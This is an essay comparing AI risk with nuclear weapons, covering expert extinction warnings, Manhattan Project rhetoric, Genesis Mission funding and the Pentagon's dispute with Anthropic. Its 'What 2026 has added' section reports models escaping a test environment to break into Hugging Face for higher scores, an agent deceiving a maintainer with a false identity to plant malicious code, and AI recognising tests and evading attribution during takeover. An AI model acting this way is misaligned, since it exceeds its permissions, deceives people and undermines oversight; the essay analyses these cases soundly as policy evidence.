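Even the modest reading requires a reason to list AI with nuclear war. One reason is scale, since few technologies could plausibly do irreversible harm to a whole civilization, including countries that had no part in building them. The other is that, in both cases, some of the people who built the technology warned about it. Scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to alert the public to what they had made, and the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement.

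AI developers know their technology better than outsiders do, and they can lose customers and invite regulation by frightening the public. Their testimony can persuade people who know nuclear weapons. One example is a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, by a retiring member of the House of Lords who once had access to information about the destruction a nuclear war would bring. It called superintelligent AI a threat "analogous in scale", a judgment based partly on what AI scientists and company heads have said.

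Company heads, however, also have something to gain from a warning, which advertises how powerful their product is and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the foreign policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) advises readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to accept it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) asks why people who believe such warnings keep working for the companies. It is fair to question their motives, but their decision to stay is little evidence about the danger. Many Manhattan Project scientists dreaded the bomb and built it anyway, because they feared that Germany would build it first.

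A bigger difference is that the scientists of late 1945 were describing a weapon they had seen work, while the signatories of 2023 were warning about systems nobody had built yet.

### The missing Hiroshima

Anyone with the right tables can estimate the effects of a nuclear explosion, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what those effects do to a city. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield. A one-megaton weapon has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so it does the same blast damage out to about four times the distance.

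Nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI, because experts disagree about how it would cause harm. In 2023 Hendrycks spoke of "numerous pathways", including AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Gibbons emphasizes the harm people do when they use a released model maliciously, whereas a warhead kills directly. Others fear that the system itself will escape control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cautioned in *A moment of historic danger*, its January 2024 Doomsday Clock statement, that any physical threat from AI would require a link to devices that act on the world.

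Without an agreed route to extinction, estimates of the risk are little more than informed guesses. Hinton once put the chance of human extinction at 50%, saying he had no idea how to calculate the true figure (Garton Ash, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, 2026). By September 2026 he was calling 10% a "not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

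Military analysts are trained to ask what a weapon does, how reliably it works, how many the enemy has and what might stop it. They can learn much of this from tests. This training can make them overlook real effects. For decades American planners counted the blast damage from nuclear weapons but mostly left out the fires, which they thought too hard to predict. But the training also protects them from inflated threats, and many remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that inspectors never found. A demonstration also convinces rivals, so after August 1945 Washington did not have to persuade Moscow that atomic bombs worked.

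The scientists who warned about the bomb before 1945 had no demonstration either, but they had a calculation. In a memorandum of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how large the explosion would be. Their figure for the uranium was much too low, but other physicists could check the reasoning, and the memorandum helped persuade the British government to pursue the bomb.

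Warnings about the political consequences fared worse. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race, but they refused. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck predicted such a race and asked for a demonstration in an uninhabited place before any attack on a city, but officials rejected the request. Hendrycks's appeal to the conversations of those years is less encouraging than it sounds, because the scientists did discuss restraint, but before Hiroshima the governments that used their physics mostly ignored their advice about controlling the bomb.

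AI warnings may also lose force when no demonstration of the danger follows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signatory of the 2023 statement, later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He says a backlash was inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions.

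### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford proposed comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Writing in *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they trace the image of sudden attack to the early Cold War and think it encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

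If enough soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would cause a nuclear winter by blocking sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and harvests would fail in countries far from the war. If the food trade also broke down, hunger might kill more people than the explosions. Scientists are unsure how much would burn, how high the soot would rise and how governments would respond. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced a series on nuclear winter by asking whether any nuclear war could be relied on to stay below the threshold for one, given the risk of escalation.

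Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack similarly see AI as a disturbance that spreads through connected systems. They point to harms already under way, such as disinformation that breeds distrust, algorithms that increase polarization, and fabricated media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

The comparison is useful with nuclear specialists because their own field includes a danger that nobody has ever seen happen, nuclear winter. Fear of it may even have changed policy. The Future of Life Institute calls that fear one of the driving forces behind American and Russian cuts in their arsenals, but the institute is an advocate, and the two governments had other reasons, including cost and better relations. Still, it is the best nuclear precedent for leaders acting on a catastrophe that exists only in models.

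Those models, however, rested on well-understood physics. Everyone already knew that the bombs worked, and scientists could partly check their results against volcanic eruptions, which also cool the planet by blocking sunlight. Nothing similar exists for superintelligence. Nuclear winter is a fairly good analogy for disinformation and cascading failures, but a much weaker one for loss of control. A speaker worried about loss of control would have to add that an AI system might deceive people and resist correction, which is the most important part of that danger.

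### What the Bulletin's 2024 article found

In *AI and the A-bomb*, which the Bulletin published in September 2024, Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons and conclude that the differences matter more. Participants in the 2026 roundtable made many of the same points, including dual use and the dominance of private firms. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Once a developer releases a model openly, other people can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards.

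They also argue that peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are clearly separate, while the same AI system could help one person find a drug and another make a nerve agent. An inspector would say they overstate a real contrast, because France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian purposes, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

One listed difference is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". But the first listed similarity is that both technologies "pose catastrophic risks", which is the claim a skeptical official would want someone to establish.

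Klyman and Piliero's advice does not depend on the answer to that question. They recommend limiting behavior even where governments cannot limit the technology. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how American and Soviet warships maneuvered near each other and required warnings of dangerous moves. States could similarly notify one another of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. An official who doubts that AI could cause extinction might still support such notifications, but they would do little to restrain a system that its developer could no longer control.

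### The danger of waiting

In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote that the world could not afford to wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima". She argued that nuclear agreements came only after people had seen what the bomb could do (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). In September the campaigner Andrea Miotti called for an immediate ban on superintelligence and rejected waiting for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

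The logic is sound if loss of control would be permanent, because only the catastrophe itself would then conclusively demonstrate the danger, and people who had lost control to a superintelligence might get no chance to respond. After the atomic bomb destroyed two cities, the world's governments were still in place to draw lessons.

Cooper's history is too neat, because agreement came slowly after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan failed, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after the bombing. Garton Ash doubts that even an AI Hiroshima would unite governments, because companies compete for profit and the United States and China compete for power.

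The case for acting early also has a weakness, because if a lack of evidence never counts against a danger, the same reasoning could justify drastic measures against almost anything. Advocates would be more convincing to defense officials if they said in advance which observations short of disaster should raise or lower concern, and which measures each would justify.

### What 2026 has added

Some observations of that kind now exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would raise their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control, though the immediate consequences were limited and missing details made its severity hard to judge. In a separate test by the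 UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and used a false identity to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

In September, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and estimated the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical, but describes the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

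In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, and opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as they could (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Days later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The evidence he cited included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

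The incidents supply part of the missing evidence. AI systems have now broken out of confinement and deceived people in pursuit of a goal, which in 2023 was mostly a prediction. The mathematics shows how fast their abilities are growing. Neither shows that people could not stop a more capable system, or that mass deaths would follow. Christiano's lectures are expert testimony about that evidence, and his revised estimate should count as a judgment, not a further demonstration.

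Christiano also gives reasons to doubt that a clear demonstration will ever come. AI systems can recognize a test and change their behavior, whereas a warhead explodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. In a real loss of control, he expects that a system could recruit human allies and sow confusion, leaving the public unable to tell whether AI, a company or a government was to blame. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his conclusion that developers should slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of this attribution problem. The company had already gone to the police when it learned, five days after announcing the attack, that OpenAI's models were responsible.

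## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Christiano wants to slow down in response to the danger, but officials in Washington have more often used the nuclear comparison to argue for speed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that outperforms people at everything. The energy secretary adopted the phrase three months later, and the White House then used it to launch its own program.

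### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, makes a Manhattan Project for AI the first of its 32 recommendations. The program would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many researchers use that term for a system about as capable as a person, but the commissioners defined it as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so they were in effect asking Congress to fund superintelligence.

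The commissioners proposed two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority grade in defense purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Tong noted in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategies. Neither step has a safety condition, so a company could receive money to build a stronger system without first showing that it could control a weaker one.

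Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, whether he thought the fear of losing control of AGI was real. He acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. This would answer a concern about who owns a weapon, but it does not address the risk of a system that its owner cannot stop.

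### "Manhattan Project 2"

In February 2025, three weeks into his job as energy secretary, Chris Wright stood outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos and described AI as the next Manhattan Project, according to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. Later that week he called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge. At both sites he spoke to people whose workplaces exist because of the original project.

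Wright's analogy put China in the place of Nazi Germany. The Tennessee radio station WUOT (2025) reported him saying that unless the United States unleashed its innovators, entrepreneurs and builders, "we will lose Manhattan Project 2". Senator Bill Hagerty, who was touring with him, talked about the energy AI would need. The visitors asked for faster construction, and accounts of the day mention no new program, budget or safety rule.

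At the day's main event in 2025, scientists from nine national laboratories tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. This limits the comparison with the Manhattan Project, because the government's scientists in 1943 were inventing the technology rather than testing a company's product.

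The Department of Energy kept using the phrase. In its *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright said, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." A later post on X, which Angry Planet quoted, promised in capital letters that the United States would win. Both statements treat the Manhattan Project only as a race that America won, not as a warning.

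### What the Genesis Mission paid for

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which his administration called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in Hendrix 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*). Officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*).

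The Genesis Mission's aim is quite different from the Commission's. The Energy Department is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and is connecting supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets to do so. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title of the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) does not signal a step toward the Commission's goal. The winning teams will use AI as a scientific instrument to simulate a fusion device, enlarge a database of RNA structures and look for better ways to extract rare earths.

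The sums are small by Manhattan Project standards. The Department of Energy announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and then invited research teams to compete for another $293 million, according to FedScoop. The largest award as of July 2026 was $60 million over three years for a project to deploy nuclear energy faster, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). Twelve further awards in October totaled $159 million. Outside partners had by then committed more than $800 million, according to a headline on the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

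Most of the federal money for the Genesis Mission came from the Energy Department's ordinary research budget, according to the think tank IFP, though a 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

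A presidential order used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but House appropriators did not treat the mission's new office as an emergency. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to support the mission. The House spending bill gave that office nothing and gave the department's existing Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president had requested, according to a briefing paper from the House Science Committee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, avoided this difficulty because the War Department hid his costs inside other budget lines and told only a handful of congressional leaders what they were for.

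On safety, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls for "risk-based cybersecurity measures" when the department brings in outside datasets. Such measures guard against theft and tampering, but a model protected from both could still act against its operators' intentions.

### How a warning becomes a reason to build

Defense audiences who hear that AI is as dangerous as the bomb assume, from experience, that a hostile power is working on it too. They conclude that their own country should build it first. Making the danger sound worse only strengthens that conclusion, because the more terrible a weapon is, the less anyone wants an enemy to be the only one who has it.

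Listeners will favor restraint instead only if they also accept that building the technology endangers the country that builds it. In 1945 that was mostly untrue of the bomb, which destroyed two Japanese cities and no American ones. Losing control of an AI system, however, would threaten its builder from the start. The Manhattan Project is a poor analogy for this danger because the bomb worked as designed. Speakers worried about loss of control therefore have to explain it separately, preferably before the Manhattan Project comes up.

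Writers have drawn very different lessons from the Manhattan Project. An essay at Common Dreams concludes that Americans should abandon the illusion that safety lies in outpacing their rivals. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and warns that China has learned this better than America has. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examines the scientists' motives in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and finds them so similar to those of AI developers that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built.

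In her September 2026 essay comparing company heads to a president with launch authority, Gibbons names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three parts of the nuclear analogy that other writers have neglected. She gives the Commission and Wright as examples, and complains in her subtitle that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She argues that the US government needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A race takes away both, because officials who believe they are in one will see a month of extra testing as a month given to China. Winning the race also doesn't reduce the misuse that worries Gibbons most, since people can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

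However, her premises also support a rival conclusion. If American companies pause and Chinese ones do not, the government may gain time at home while the threat from abroad grows. The argument for space and time is therefore strongest for measures that barely reduce a country's lead, such as testing before release, and weaker for a long halt by one country.

In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects that nuclear analogies for AI are too comforting. He argues that people in an uncertain situation reach for a story whose ending they know, and in the story of the nuclear arms race, governments managed the danger and the West won. An official who invokes Los Alamos may intend a warning, but also reminds the audience that things turned out all right.

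### The race that Germany was not running

The physicists who urged Roosevelt to build a bomb were afraid that Hitler would get one first. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, but it was mistaken. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash program. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives this account. Also in June 1942, Roosevelt approved the plan for a full-scale American effort.

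In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg captured papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned at about the same time that there was no German bomb to fear, and he left. He was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason, and he later helped found Pugwash. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and work at Los Alamos continued, leading to the test in July.

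Rotblat later described why his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Fear of a rival had started the project, but by the time that fear was gone, the scientists had other reasons to continue, none of which depended on Germany. This may be the history's most useful warning for people who support an AI race because they expect it to end when the threat does.

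The Bulletin article does not blame the scientists for what they believed in 1942, given how little they knew, but it advises finding out what a rival is doing before racing to beat it. It also cites the "missile gap" that American experts feared in the late 1950s. By 1961, intelligence analysts could count only four Soviet intercontinental missiles against about 40 American ones. Kuiken, by contrast, told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for warning. The Commission's own report found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power.

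Some history supports him. American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely arrive in 1953, but it came in 1949. Governments have both imagined rivals and underestimated real ones, so the German case doesn't show whether China is racing. China is plainly developing advanced AI, and its companies release models that anyone can examine, which is far more than the Allies knew about German physics in 1942. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Beijing has a crash program for superintelligence. If it doesn't, an American project "dedicated to racing" could prompt it to start one.

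### The case for a government project

A better argument than the Commission's for a state-led effort rests on safety as much as speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the government will end up taking charge because no start-up can handle superintelligence.

The argument for a Manhattan Project for AI starts with security. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them has the finished product. Companies can hire guards and encrypt their disks, but they are not well placed to defend against a foreign intelligence service. A government can put the work on isolated networks at guarded sites and vet everyone who enters, as it does for nuclear weapons.

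Central authority could matter even more. When several companies compete, one that halts training after an alarming test loses ground to the others. The director of a single project could stop for a month without losing ground to a domestic competitor. If the project was also well ahead of foreign rivals, it could use part of that lead for safety research. The Manhattan Project is a somewhat encouraging precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues worked through the physics until they were satisfied that it would not.

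But a director with the power to stop the work may choose not to use it. Groves's project was under orders to produce a weapon quickly, and scientists who wanted to hold back lacked the authority to do so. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the agency was too soft on the industry it was promoting. An AI project would need a safety authority that did not answer to the person responsible for winning. The Commission's proposal for an AI project does not include one. Supporters of the safety argument therefore have reason to be wary of endorsing that proposal just because it would also put the government in charge.

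### Could secrecy buy time?

A Manhattan Project for AI would depend on keeping a lead, and therefore on keeping secrets. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the original project's leaks in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of the project's lessons for people developing other dangerous technologies.

The Manhattan Project failed to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union, though few projects have tried harder. The Army censored letters, kept workers from knowing what they were making and built whole towns behind fences. Its counterintelligence officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, but they missed the most important leaks. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The secrecy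 itself also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its atomic bomb. Perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. An extra year or two would be a lot of time for AI safety research, if it were used for that. The United States used its four years to pursue a failed plan for international control and to build more bombs.

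An AI project would have more to lose from a single theft than the Manhattan Project did. Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Secrecy would therefore matter more to an AI project than it did to the Manhattan Project, but the secrets would be harder to keep because researchers take ideas with them when they move between companies, and paying customers can study a model's answers.

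Secrecy can also make work less safe. Richard Feynman told a story about visiting Oak Ridge after Los Alamos grew worried about how workers there were storing enriched uranium. Nobody had told them what it was for, so they did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The plant became safer after Los Alamos insisted on explaining this to them. AI safety researchers would face a similar problem if they were not cleared to see the results they needed, and outside scientists could not check the project's claims. A rival that did not know what the project was doing might assume the worst and try to sabotage it.

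Genesis, for its part, is hardly secret. In August 2026 the Energy Department launched something called the Genesis Open Models Initiative.

### Comparing the money

In its account of the February roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists put the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, compared with more than $400 billion for AI data centers. By those figures, the AI effort is more than eight times as large, though the figures should be treated with some caution.

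The first figure has to be in today's money. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so the project's $2.2 billion comes to about $40 billion, spread over more than three years. The second figure is probably for a single year, since it is close to what the largest American technology companies invested in 2025 alone. The project cost something like $12 billion a year in today's money, so annual AI spending is more than 30 times as large.

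Adjusting for inflation ignores how much the economy has grown. According to the Bulletin article, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The same share today would be a little over $120 billion. AI's $400 billion is about 1.3% of GDP, roughly three times the project's share.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | AI data centers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, today's prices | About $40 billion | Over $400 billion | About 10 |
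| Average per year | About $12 billion | Over $400 billion, if the figure is for one year | Over 30 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% (1944) | About 1.3% | About 3 |

Share of GDP is probably the fairest measure of national effort, and also the least dramatic. Even that comparison is imperfect, because data centers run search engines, online shops and office software as well as frontier AI, while all of the Manhattan Project's spending went toward the bomb.

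The Manhattan Project, like AI companies today, spent heavily on physical infrastructure. More than four-fifths of its budget went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the best-known physicists worked. AI companies put similarly large sums into buildings, chips and power. But the government paid for the Manhattan Project, while private investors fund most AI development. The average Genesis award is less than a thousandth of a year's private investment in AI, and all the awards together are well under a hundredth. A government that wanted to lead the field would have to spend over $100 billion a year or work through the companies that already have the computing hardware. It would then have to decide whether to own those companies or only direct them.

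### One bomb and many products

Kuiken described the Manhattan Project to Axios as a set of contracts with industry, and it did work through companies. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. But DuPont had no civilian customers for plutonium. It took a fee of one dollar, gave up the patents and was glad to leave after the war. An AI company under government contract would still have its ordinary business, and the model it built for the government would be closely related to the ones it sold to everyone else.

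The wartime project also had a single customer, the Army, which knew it needed a bomb that would explode and fit inside an aircraft. Groves could therefore judge every task by whether it brought delivery closer.

AI development has no such day. A company releases a model, millions of people use it, and the revenue and lessons go into the next model a few months later. Panda and LaRoche, quoted by Gibbons, point out that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的"曼哈顿计划"* (2026), whose title denies that the AI race is a modern Manhattan Project, Tooze says AI came out of the private sector and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

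This makes "acquiring" AGI a strange goal for a government program. A system that beats people at most tasks but not all could already be very dangerous, yet it would fall short of the Commission's definition, and no single test would show that a system had met it. Reaching the goal first would not end the race either, because rivals would keep improving their own systems, much as the Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb after Hiroshima. A safety rule that applied only once the goal was reached would come too late, so the rules would have to cover each new model, including commercial ones.

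## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: who controls the technology

A government that relies on commercial AI must settle who decides how its forces may use it. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over that question for most of 2026, first in negotiations and then in two courts.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions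 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic is well placed to judge how reliable its own product is. But the surveillance argument is largely about what the law ought to forbid, and a company has no more authority on that than anyone else.

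Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as indispensable.

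Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, prohibited Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used it. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March, under two laws.

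The department's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael feared that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and wrote that Anthropic had claimed a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

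The telephone call is the most persuasive part of Michael's case. Anthropic may have meant its offer to show flexibility, but no commander wants to wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an operation.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that once the military is running a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. The company can only offer a new model, which the department tests before using.

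Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Her evidence included an email about the contract talks that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which rested on a 2018 procurement security law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. It was less persuaded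 by the company's point that it has no remote "kill switch", because Anthropic shapes each new version's behavior through training and the military cannot use old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, she read the word as covering deliberate deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a protection against foreign spies has become a means of coercing suppliers.

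The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about motive. They thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. For now the military can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling set aside Hegseth's wider boycott.

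On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

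Anthropic's case suggests that warnings about AI can be used against the people who make them. Anthropic had cited Claude's unreliability as a reason for limits. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's loss of trust in the vendor, could justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out.

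### How nuclear law divides control

American nuclear law has always mixed public and private roles, so it is too simple to contrast a privately made AI model with a bomb that belongs wholly to the state.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came closest to a complete state monopoly. It gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The commission also owned every plant that could produce this material, with minor exceptions for research. Information about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was automatically secret unless the commission released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

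Congress also gave custody of the weapons to the commission, and the armed forces could have them only if the president ordered it. The military did not hold most of the stockpile until the later 1950s.

The monopoly made it almost impossible to develop a civilian nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore let private companies build and own reactors under federal licenses. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The government kept control of weapons, and the secrecy rule remained in force. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people,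 since thousands of researchers publish on the methods behind frontier models.

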